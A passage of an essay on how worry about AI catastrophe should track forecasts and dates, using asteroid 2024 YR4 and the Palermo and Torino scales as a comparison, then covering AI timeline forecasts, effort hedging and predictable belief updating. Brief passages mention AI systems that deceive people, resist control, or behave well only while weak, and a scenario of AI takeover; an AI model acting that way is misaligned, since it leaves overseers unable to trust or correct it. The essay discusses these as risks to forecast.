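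The probability kept climbing until 18 February, when NASA put it at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger (NASA, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). It fell to 1.5% the next day and 0.28% the day after that. By 25 February, ESA had it at 0.001% and the Torino level was back to 0 (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*, 2025).

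The impact would have released about 8 megatons, enough to wipe out a major city, according to Live Science's *Chance of 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4 smashing into Earth rises yet again*. At that energy, the Palermo formula gives the peak impact probability of 3.1% a score of about −0.16, slightly below the background risk. The formula assumes that an impact of this energy happens once every 176 years, but ESA (2025) says that an asteroid this size hits the Earth only once every few thousand years. A rate of one in 3,000 years would raise the score to about +1. Even for asteroids, uncertainty about the background rate can move the score by a whole point, as much as a tenfold change in the time left.

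The asteroid Apophis had a similar peak probability of impact, 2.7%, in 2004. The possible impact was 25 years away rather than eight, but Apophis is 335 metres across. According to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, Apophis reached Torino level 4 and a Palermo score of +1.10, so its size more than made up for the later date.

### Why the probability rose before it collapsed

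When the probability of impact was 1.8%, ESA said it expected the figure to rise and then fall, if the asteroid followed the pattern of earlier ones. Astronomers start with a wide region of space where the asteroid might be on the date of the possible impact. New observations shrink that region, and as long as it still includes the Earth, the Earth fills a larger share of it, so the probability rises.

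Suppose each batch of observations rules out a fifth of the region. There is a four-in-five chance that the Earth is still inside, in which case the probability of impact rises by a quarter, and a one-in-five chance that it is outside, in which case the probability falls to zero. If the Earth stays inside through five batches, a 1% probability becomes about 3%. A rise is likely at every step, but the average of the possible results, weighted by their likelihood, always equals the current estimate, so nobody should have raised the estimate in advance. The asteroid's path was the same throughout. Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defence office, made this point to CBS News while the probability was still high.

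The chance of a lunar impact then also rose, from 0.8% in mid-February 2025 to 1.7% by the end of the month. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope later raised it from 3.8% to 4.3%, according to EarthSky (2026). The impact itself would not have endangered the Earth, but Wiegert, Brown and colleagues (2025) calculated in *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* that debris from the Moon might expose satellites to years' worth of meteoroids in a few days.

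Astronomers had not expected to see the asteroid again until 2028, but the Webb telescope photographed it on 18 and 26 February 2026, and on 5 March NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, now expect it to pass 22,900 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 800 km. The new observations made the prediction 32 times as precise and ruled out any collision with the Earth in the next hundred years. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, found what may be the same asteroid in telescope images from 2016. If they are right, it will miss the Moon by about 22,000 km, which fits the Webb result.

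### What carries over to AI

An asteroid that matched the forty-year case would be by far the most alarming ever found. Chesley and colleagues list an asteroid 1.7 km across, roughly big enough for a global catastrophe, and put the background rate for impacts that large at 1.5 in a million per year. If such an asteroid had a 10% chance of hitting in 2066, it would score +3.2, compared with +4.2 if the date were four years away. The later date lowers the score by one point, which makes little difference for a threat that large.

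A Palermo score can't be calculated for AI because there is no measured background rate to divide by. Someone could borrow a rate from another kind of global disaster, but the score would then depend mostly on which disaster they chose, even though it would look like a measurement. With a background rate of one in a million per year, a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in forty years scores +3.4. With a rate of one in a thousand, which might be a guess at the risk of a devastating nuclear war, it scores +0.4.

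AI risk also can't be calculated from an orbit. The three centres that tracked 2024 YR4 used different methods, but their peak estimates were close, at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%, because they applied the same well-tested physics to the same observations. They also knew roughly when better information would come, whereas nobody can name a month by which the main uncertainties about AI will be settled. An international group that plans space missions against asteroids normally starts work when an object over 50 metres across has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. Borzych records that 2024 YR4 met those criteria, but the group decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in April or May, because by then it would know more and would have lost little time.

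For the same reason, people shouldn't expect the AI estimate to collapse because the asteroid's did. An asteroid's estimated chance of impact usually rises and then falls because Earth is a small, fixed target inside a shrinking region of possible positions. If the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 10% to 20%, that pattern would be no reason to expect it to drop to zero.

Rating an asteroid doesn't change its path, so astronomers can calculate the chance that 2024 YR4 will hit if left alone and treat a mission to deflect it as a separate matter. Warnings about AI, however, reach the people who build and regulate it. Governments might respond by imposing safety rules, or companies might hurry so that a less careful rival doesn't build it first. A forecaster who estimates the risk at 10% therefore has to assume something about how people will respond. If the forecaster assumes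 they will ignore the danger, and they instead act on it, the true risk may be 3% even though the original estimate wasn't wrong.

The principle that larger harms deserve attention further in advance still applies to AI. It doesn't depend on a background rate or an orbit, only on the fact that delay does more harm when more people could die. Under the asteroid planners' rule, a 10% chance of global catastrophe in forty years would easily qualify for mission planning. The Torino scale is less clear, because forty years is beyond the horizon for level 6 but well within the horizon for level 7, and the published wording gives no probability that separates the two. Neither rule supports ignoring a threat of this size merely because it is forty years away.

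Governments and space agencies are responsible for the planning, though, and on the Torino scale an object merits at most attention from the public. Detlef Koschny, who chairs the mission-planning group, told Scientific American during the 2024 YR4 alert that "for now I would not be worried".

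## Whether worry should be tied to a date

Astronomers were unsure whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth, but they knew that any impact would come on 22 December 2032. Nobody has a date like that for an AI catastrophe. A 35-year-old who expects one in 2066 has picked one of many possible years, and if they worry only about that year, they will be unprepared if the danger arrives in 2045.

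### Why the range is so wide

In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord advises people to have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, partly because well-informed people disagree. Early in 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median estimate of 2045 for AI that can do all remote work. Anyone who adopts a narrow range has to assume that everyone whose estimate falls outside it is almost certainly wrong, including people who know as much as they do.

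Ord's other reason is that individual forecasters give wide ranges, even those known for expecting AGI soon. He cites Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely single year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. The distribution is lopsided because the AI can't arrive earlier than today but could take decades, so the most likely year comes before the median.

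Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord's own timeline is even broader, with a median of 2038 and a range of 3 to 100 years.

This is a good argument against narrow timelines, but it doesn't show where a broad one should be centred. Some of the disagreement is also about what to forecast. Amodei's geniuses and Erdil's remote workers are different milestones, and either might arrive without anyone being able to say exactly when. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which is easy to see from the valley but has no clear edge for the hikers who climb into it.

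The 35-year-old could start from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The median expert gives an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance that it will come by 2039. So even on one of the more cautious forecasts of 2026, the 35-year-old should allow a roughly 20% chance (0.8 × 0.25) of AGI by the time they are 48.

### One team's changing dates

The year most people associate with AI catastrophe is 2027, because of Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within that year. The group behind it, the AI Futures Project, has published its forecasts ever since, so outsiders can see how they changed and why. It uses three milestones:

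- An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so good that the company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this as AGI.

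The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought each milestone at least as likely as not.

| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
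| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | during 2027 | during 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the earlier history. In 2018 Kokotajlo's answers on a forecasting site implied a median of about 2070, slightly later than the date in the forty-year case. By November 2020 he thought there was an even chance of passing the point of no return by 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021.

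During 2025, both men moved their dates later. Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. Lifland moved his date after correcting errors in the group's model and taking account of evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, then moved it again when a new model gave later dates.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their median dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Their main evidence was a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, of the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time this length takes to double from five and a half months to four. In August 2026 the group added two other methods, which extrapolate from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers.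 All three methods gave similar dates.

The largest change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself.

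In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, though the group wants companies and governments to do so.

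### How much the November evidence supports

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that AI improves through more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power for training grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before to double the total pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to speed up four to nine times. Cotra then allows for the easiest discoveries running out and gets about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

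If faster research produces better AI, which then speeds up research further, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, finds the large speed-ups hard to believe. He calculates that if AI made each researcher even seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team to use the latest AI instead of an older model. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies that AI makes researchers only about 1.3 times faster. The two cases aren't quite comparable, because OpenAI's researchers would have kept the older model and so were valuing only the latest improvement. But the survey result is still a good reason to distrust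 a poll in which people report working twelve times as fast.

Tadepalli also points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the explanation, but did not rule out faster growth in computing power for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more computers when they become more productive. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone could make progress 1.24 times as fast.

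The measurement is also uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the most important reasoning.

AGI may also arrive some time after AI research is automated, because AI that is superb at AI research may still need data from hospitals, courts and factories before it can outdo the experts there. METR's evidence has no bearing on how long that would take. Williams (2026), who is sympathetic to the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that their best arguments show at most that change will be slower and more uneven than the alarmed forecasters expect, without showing that those forecasters are wrong about where AI is heading.

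The longer forecasts also have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared dated forecasts with what happened. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Williams notes that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, solved one of those problems in November 2026 by proving the Riemann hypothesis. Todd found that professional forecasters with excellent records on world politics did worse on AI than the AI experts. Company leaders were only a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to 18 months.

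The expert panel gave its 2050 median in the spring of 2026, before METR's investigation, so the median would probably be earlier now. Still, most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic growth by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Underestimating how fast AI's test scores would rise doesn't prove that a forecaster is also underestimating how fast AI will transform society, and a date for catastrophe depends on the speed of that transformation at least as much as on test scores.

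Someone can still have reasons for a median estimate in the 2060s, such as expecting long delays between brilliant AI researchers and AI that could overpower anyone, or expecting people to lose control gradually. But it has become much harder to justify giving the next ten years almost no probability.

The group's revisions also show why a median is a poor basis for worry. Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about three years later and then most of the way back. Someone whose worry followed it would have relaxed through 2025 and become alarmed in November 2026, although early arrival was a serious possibility throughout. The whole range is a better guide, but people disagree about that too. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and use the same model, yet in the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, Kokotajlo's 80% range for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from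 June 2027 to October 2070.

### Dividing effort among the dates

Someone who is unsure when dangerous AI might arrive can't prepare fully for every possible date. Hedging means putting some effort into preparing for a possibility that will probably not happen, because being unprepared for it would do so much harm. Ord recommends hedging against AI that comes soon, since that is when the world will be least ready. How far to hedge depends on the probability of each date and on how much difference today's work can make.

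Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a threat arriving in 5 years, 40% to 15 years and 40% to 40 years. Suppose also that work done now has three times as much leverage on the earliest threat as on the latest, and one and a half times as much on the middle one as on the latest. The earliest threat gets the most leverage because few people will have time to help with it. Each date's weight is its probability multiplied by its leverage, and its share of the effort is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

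| Threat arrives in | Probability | Leverage | Weight | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 3 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 15 years | 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 40 years | 40% | 1 | 0.4 | 25% |

The earliest date gets almost twice the share its probability alone would give it. The probability-weighted average of the three dates is 23 years away, and a plan built around it would aim at a year in which this person doesn't expect the threat at all.

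Splitting the effort makes sense only if extra work on each date brings diminishing returns. If every hour did as much good as the last, all the effort should go to the date with the largest weight. Suppose instead that putting a share x of the effort into a date with weight w yields a benefit of w × log(x), so that each doubling of effort on that date helps equally. Benefit then grows at a rate of w/x as effort is added. The best plan makes this rate equal for every date, because otherwise moving some effort from a date with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would increase the total benefit. The rates are equal when each x is proportional to its w, as in the table.

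The leverage figures are invented, and the shares are sensitive to them. If it is already too late for most work to help with a threat in five years, its leverage might be 1 instead of 3, and its share would fall from 37.5% to about 17%. The 35-year-old would also start from different probabilities. If they give 5% to the earliest date, 15% to the middle one and 80% to the last, the original leverage figures produce shares of about 13%, 19% and 68%. Nearly a third of the effort would then go to the two earlier dates, which have a combined probability of only 20% by their estimate.

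These shares describe what a whole society or a large funder should do. One person usually does better to specialise, and the best speciality depends on what others have neglected. Ord thinks the world does too little about AI that comes soon, while people who already work on AI safety may be doing too little about AI that comes late. The shares also apply to work rather than worry, because leverage over a threat is a reason to work on it but not a reason to fear it more.

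Slow projects lose less value under this kind of planning than many people expect. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book about the largest risks, because a book needs about five years to have much influence. Then he noticed that he gave transformative AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so the book's expected value was still 80% of what it would be with no deadline. The book would still be better than a quick project if, given enough time, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good.

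That figure depends on Ord's timeline. Kokotajlo's median of 2030, as Ord reports it, was four years away, so on that forecast the same book would lose more than half its value, while for someone confident of 2066 it would lose almost nothing. Ord adds that fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, which favours work that helps immediately. Some options take five to ten years to produce results, such as doing a doctorate, starting a new field of research or pursuing a career in government. Ord guesses that when such an option would otherwise be a person's best, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for all this.

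Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when the crucial events come later. No single project could pass both tests. A treaty that takes 25 years is useless in 2027, and an emergency pause next spring does little about a danger in 2066 unless somebody uses the extra time. The standard is reasonable for everyone's efforts taken together, which is how Ord wants people to think about them.

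### The case for naming a year

Giving a date is useful even when dates are this uncertain, because a forecast with no date, such as "AI will be very powerful some day", can't turn out to be wrong. The dates in AI 2027 made it possible to grade the scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%.

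A prediction needs a clear definition of the event as well as a date, so that people can check whether it came true. Nathan Benaich, an investor who publishes the annual State of AI Report, ended the 2026 edition with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that Benaich marks his own predictions every year and judged two of the last set right, five partly right and three wrong. But he never defined AGI, so it isn't clear how he will mark this one.

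Anthropic described in more detail the powerful AI that it expected by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will have clearly failed by the middle of that year, but says it is hard to tell how likely the company thought it was. A miss would be mildly embarrassing if Anthropic meant 60% and seriously embarrassing if it meant 95%. A testable claim therefore needs a probability as well as a milestone and a date.

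Specific dates also get people's attention. *AI 2027* reached a very large audience, and a version with a range such as 2027 to 2060 would probably have reached a smaller one. This is a guess, since nobody published that version, but it fits the finding that people attend to tasks with a deadline even when other tasks matter more.

### When people hear a deadline

People's readiness to respond to dates also causes trouble. When *AI 2027* came out, its forecasters thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 during the writing, and that the team kept 2027 partly because it "would be annoying to change". Other team members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The piece suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning that about four in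 five futures would be slower. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that any one detail of the scenario was unlikely, and he put the chance that the AI would have the particular goals described at perhaps 10% or 20%.

Many readers still took the scenario as a prediction for 2027. When the forecasters published later dates, the Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old most likely year with a new median. This exaggerated the change, because the group's distributions had a long tail of late dates, which put the median later than the most likely year. The newspapers could have been more careful, but the group should have expected people to remember the year in the scenario's title.

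Ord expects the date in the title to do damage in 2027, when people who heard it may write off the forecasters, and perhaps everyone who shares their concern. He thinks most people take a named year as the point from which they can complain that nothing has happened. The November forecasts have made 2027 look less unreasonable than it did when Ord was writing. But if the date turns out to be right, that will be luck, because the title's creators thought a later date more likely than not.

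Campaigners against climate change have had similar trouble. In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, reported that holding global warming to 1.5°C would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Because 2030 was twelve years away, newspapers and protesters turned this into "twelve years left" to save the planet. The IPCC had also estimated that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 at its current rate, but the slogan reflected only the earliest year in that range.

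Some climate researchers objected to the 2030 deadline. Myles Allen, an Oxford physicist who helped write the IPCC report, argued in *The Conversation* in 2019 that climate change was already doing harm and that every half degree would add more, with no sudden catastrophe due in 2030. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, published by Asayama and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change* the same year, urged the IPCC to challenge the deadline openly. They feared that it would breed cynicism as it passed and make desperate measures look necessary. Defenders could reply that the deadline helped bring huge numbers of people onto the streets in 2019, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the protests' leaders or the weather.

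Allen's objection applies less well to AI, because an AI takeover could have a point of no return. Climate damage grows with each fraction of a degree, so action in 2031 would still help a great deal. The worry about credibility applies more strongly to AI, because physicists can calculate how fast emissions must fall to meet a target, while AI forecasters who share a model can differ by forty years.

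The climate date was also a deadline for action. The IPCC worked out what governments would have to do by 2030 to meet a goal they had chosen, and anyone can check whether they have done it without knowing when disaster will strike. People concerned about AI could set similar deadlines, such as a year by which inspectors should have a reliable way to detect a forbidden system. If inspectors still lack one by then, the people who were supposed to develop it have failed, but the forecast of danger is no less credible.

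The 35-year-old can avoid most of the confusion by not tying the worry to a single year. With the probabilities used above, a 10% chance of catastrophe splits into about 2% in the next two decades and 8% around the 2060s. A 2% chance by the mid-2040s is harder to remember than the year 2066, but it gives them something to plan for now.

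## How worry should change as the date comes closer or passes

The 35-year-old who splits a 10% chance of catastrophe into 2% by the mid-2040s and 8% around the 2060s will revise those numbers as news about AI arrives and some of the dates they worry about pass without incident. They can't know what the news will be, but they can often guess how it will make them feel. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) argues that if they can foresee that better AI will frighten them, they should already be worried.

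### Fear that a person can foresee

After GPT-4 came out in 2023, Carlsmith noticed that many people tried it, found it better than earlier models and became much more worried about AI. That makes sense for anyone who hadn't expected AI to improve so fast. But someone who fully expected the improvement has learned very little from it, and if it frightens them anyway, they were probably wrong to be so calm before.

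The argument depends on the rule that the probability a person gives to something today should equal the average of the probabilities they might give it tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. People can still predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, will almost certainly become surer. But the likely rise is one percentage point, and there is a 1% chance of a fall of 99 points, so the average stays at 99%. The estimates for asteroid 2024 YR4 followed the same rule, with a rise likely at each step and a smaller chance of a collapse.

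In Carlsmith's main example, a person thinks it 80% likely that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

But before the model exists, the person may imagine that a scary smart model would raise their estimate to just 20%. That gives 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. If the model then arrives and they jump to 50%, the 18% was too low all along, because they had expected the model that changed their mind.

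In theory, this person could also lose money. Suppose they agree today that if the model is scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They think the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, so they expect a profit of $10. When the model arrives and is scary smart, they value the ticket at $50 but have to sell it for $30, a loss of $20. Nobody could collect on such a bet, but it shows that the two estimates conflict.

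Carlsmith made this mistake himself in a 2021 report, where he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Dividing the first number by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. So he was predicting that once he saw machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel 92% sure that there would be no catastrophe. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk.

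The 35-year-old can check their 10% in the same way. If they think dangerously capable AI is 80% likely to arrive, their 10% implies a 12.5% chance of disaster once it does. If that seems too low when they picture the AI existing, they should raise the 10% now.

### How far a probability can be expected to grow

The averaging rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let p be the probability today and q the chance that it will later be at least x times as large. A probability can't be negative, so the average later probability is at least q × x × p. That average must equal p, so q is at most 1/x.

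The limit holds even for a probability that rises and later falls back. Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value always equals its present one. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the limit applies to the highest value ever reached by a martingale that never goes below zero, and *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (2023) restates his inequality. The earlier argument still works because, if the person stopped revising their estimate the first time it reached x times p, the average would still be p.

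Someone who puts the risk at 10% should therefore think there is at most an even chance that their estimate will ever reach 20%, and at most a one-in-five chance that it will ever reach 50%. The limit is strictest for people who think the risk is tiny. The philosopher David Thorstad once put it at one in five million, though he now thinks even that is too high and doubts that estimating AI risk is methodologically sound. Someone at one in five million should think there is at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. If seeing an impressive new model would move them to 1%, they must think such a model is almost impossible.

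The same reasoning applies to people who are waiting for some authority to take the danger seriously. Suppose someone intends to keep their estimate of the probability of catastrophe below 0.1% until a leading scientific journal publishes the case for worry. If they think there is a 10% chance of such a paper, and that it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe should think there is at most a 1% chance that they will ever drop to 99%.

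There is no such limit on how likely a small probability is to fall. A 10% estimate can have a 60% chance of dropping to 5% if it has a 40% chance of rising to 17.5%. Carlsmith thinks that people who consider a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to become less worried over the years, because evidence tends to lead towards the truth and they believe the truth is reassuring. If they become steadily more worried instead, they have reason to suspect their first estimate was too low.

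These limits make sense only for estimates that somebody has thought about. Carlsmith imagines asking someone for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. They might say one in 10⁵⁰ and, a second later, one in 10⁴⁰. The estimate has risen ten-billion-fold without any new evidence, but only because people can't produce sensible numbers on that scale. Carlsmith also warns against protecting an old estimate for the sake of consistency. Someone who said 0.1% last year without much thought and now has good reasons for 10% should say "oops" and move straight to 10%.

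### The river with a missing sign

Sometimes a person should expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI experts about the future. Someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there isn't one, a sign one mile down will say so. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is 8%. They will probably pass the one-mile point without seeing a sign, and their chance of dying will then rise to 10%.

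They know this in advance, but they would be wrong to say 10% now, because there is still a 20% chance that the sign appears and the danger drops to zero. The weighted average of the two outcomes is 8%.

Grace's other example is a car trip planned for 3 p.m. that has a 10% chance of being cancelled. The risk of an accident that day rises slightly as 3 p.m. approaches without a cancellation, then falls during the drive as less of the road remains.

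Someone with a fairly relaxed view of AI can also have reason to worry more as time passes. They may think that AGI will probably arrive by 2070 and will probably be safe, but that nobody will be able to confirm its safety until it exists. A long slump in AI research would reassure them, so each year without one should make them a little more worried, until AGI arrives and they find out how dangerous it is.

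How much more worried someone should become when the AI arrives depends on how they reached their estimate. Two people reached 10% by different routes. The first person's estimate should rise only to 12.5% when the AI arrives, while the second's should rise to 50%. That fivefold increase has a one-in-five chance of happening, the highest chance the limit allows for an increase that large. If the first person also jumps to 50%, they must have learned something new about the danger, or they never really believed their 12.5%.

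The river example assumes that nobody can hear the waterfall from upstream. Drivers likewise seldom know about an accident until a moment before it happens. AI is probably only partly like this. Researchers can already test whether models deceive people and whether safety methods work, so some of the evidence should arrive early. But an AI system might behave well only while it is weak. Carlsmith calls this a "King Lear problem", after the king whose daughters flattered him until he had given them his kingdom. The more of the danger takes this form, the more reasonable it is to stay worried while everything looks fine.

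### What should raise concern, and what shouldn't

As a date approaches, several kinds of news can properly make the 35-year-old more concerned:

- AI improves faster than they expected, or a slowdown they were counting on doesn't come.
- Tests find that AI systems deceive people or resist control more often than they expected.
- Safety research or regulation that they had assumed would be ready falls behind.
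- Informed people who used to disagree with them change their minds for reasons of their own.

Vividness alone shouldn't change how worried we are. In April 2023, Carlsmith opened a paper about a simulated town where 25 AI characters held a Valentine's Day party, and he felt himself become more inclined to believe that our own world is a simulation. A friend had told him months earlier that experiments like this were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. He was moved by the charming picture of the town, which gave him no new evidence. He suspects that people will make the same mistake about whether AI can feel, changing their minds only when it gets a human face.

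In the version of the forty-year case that puts the whole 10% between years 36 and 45, the chance of catastrophe within ten years is zero today and will be 10% in 2061, even if nothing surprising happens in between. This doesn't break the averaging rule, because "within ten years" refers to a different decade each time. The probability that the catastrophe will ever happen stays at 10%. It makes sense to give the threat more practical attention as its decade approaches if there are things that people can only do near the time, but not to conclude that the catastrophe has become more likely.

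Even a sound estimate should change quite often. Kwa calculates in *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* that an estimate that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time will take 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%. The average number of steps is p × (1 − p) divided by the square of the step size, so an estimate of 10% would take about 900 steps, or roughly 22 a year over forty years. Someone replied that if a catastrophe would come without warning, the estimate would hardly move from week to week and then jump to 100%. The two eventually agreed that small weekly changes are reasonable under many assumptions, but that people shouldn't try to make them or fixate on individual news articles.

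By the same formula, an estimate that starts at 10% should make, on average, only about two moves of twenty percentage points in its entire history. Augenblick and Rabin, in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, show more generally that a sound reasoner's beliefs move, on average, only as much as the reasoner's uncertainty shrinks. Someone who goes from 10% to 30% and back every month, and is no nearer to an answer, is probably reporting a mood. Carlsmith admits to good and bad days of this kind. Grace thinks they happen because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and a different part comes to mind each day.

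### Whether to trust a frightened future self

If fear distorts judgement, people shouldn't adopt today the beliefs they will have when they are afraid. Philosophers have debated a general version of this problem. Van Fraassen (1995) defends a principle called Reflection, roughly that people should treat their future selves as experts. Most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who knew that the sirens' song would make him lose his judgement and had his sailors tie him to the mast. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, concludes that people have to follow the principle only if they are certain that they will respond properly to true evidence. Few people could be certain that they will respond properly in the week a superintelligent machine appears.

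Carlsmith accepts the objection in some cases. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand. He generally trusts his future self about AI, though, because his future self will have seen a lot more of it. He also thinks that some things are hard to grasp from a distance. For example, a soldier at the front knows what a casualty is better than a journalist who may have the right number of them.

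He applies the same standard to good news. If his future self looks at advanced AI and isn't frightened, he will count that as evidence that he is too worried today. Trusting his future self only when it is afraid would be inconsistent.

The soldier knows how bad war is but is poorly placed to estimate how many people will die in it. Similarly, being close to powerful AI might rightly change how bad a catastrophe seems without showing that one is more likely. A fear of flying is also easier to assess than a fear of AI, because the nervous flyer can look up how often planes crash, and those figures already account for the time in the air. No such figures exist for what happens after people build superintelligence, so nobody can check whether fear of it is a phobia.

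Much of Carlsmith's argument holds even if the future self is unreliable. He found the fault in his 5% by dividing it by 65% and thinking about the answer, which he could do while calm. Someone who expects to be frightened can likewise ask what reasons they would give for the fear. If they can already give those reasons, they should count them now. If they can't think of any, the fear they expect may be no better founded than the flyer's.

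The philosopher Kevin Dorst challenges the averaging rule itself. He argues that people can rationally foresee a change in their average belief when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning hard to interpret. He describes someone who is unsure about two political questions and knows that people like him nearly always become either Republicans, who say yes to both, or Democrats, who say no to both. This person can predict that he will become more confident that the two answers go together. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* disputes that such a shift can be rational. Much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous, so if Dorst is right, a foreseeable rise in worry won't always be a mistake, though it would still be worth asking what is causing it.

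### When a date passes quietly

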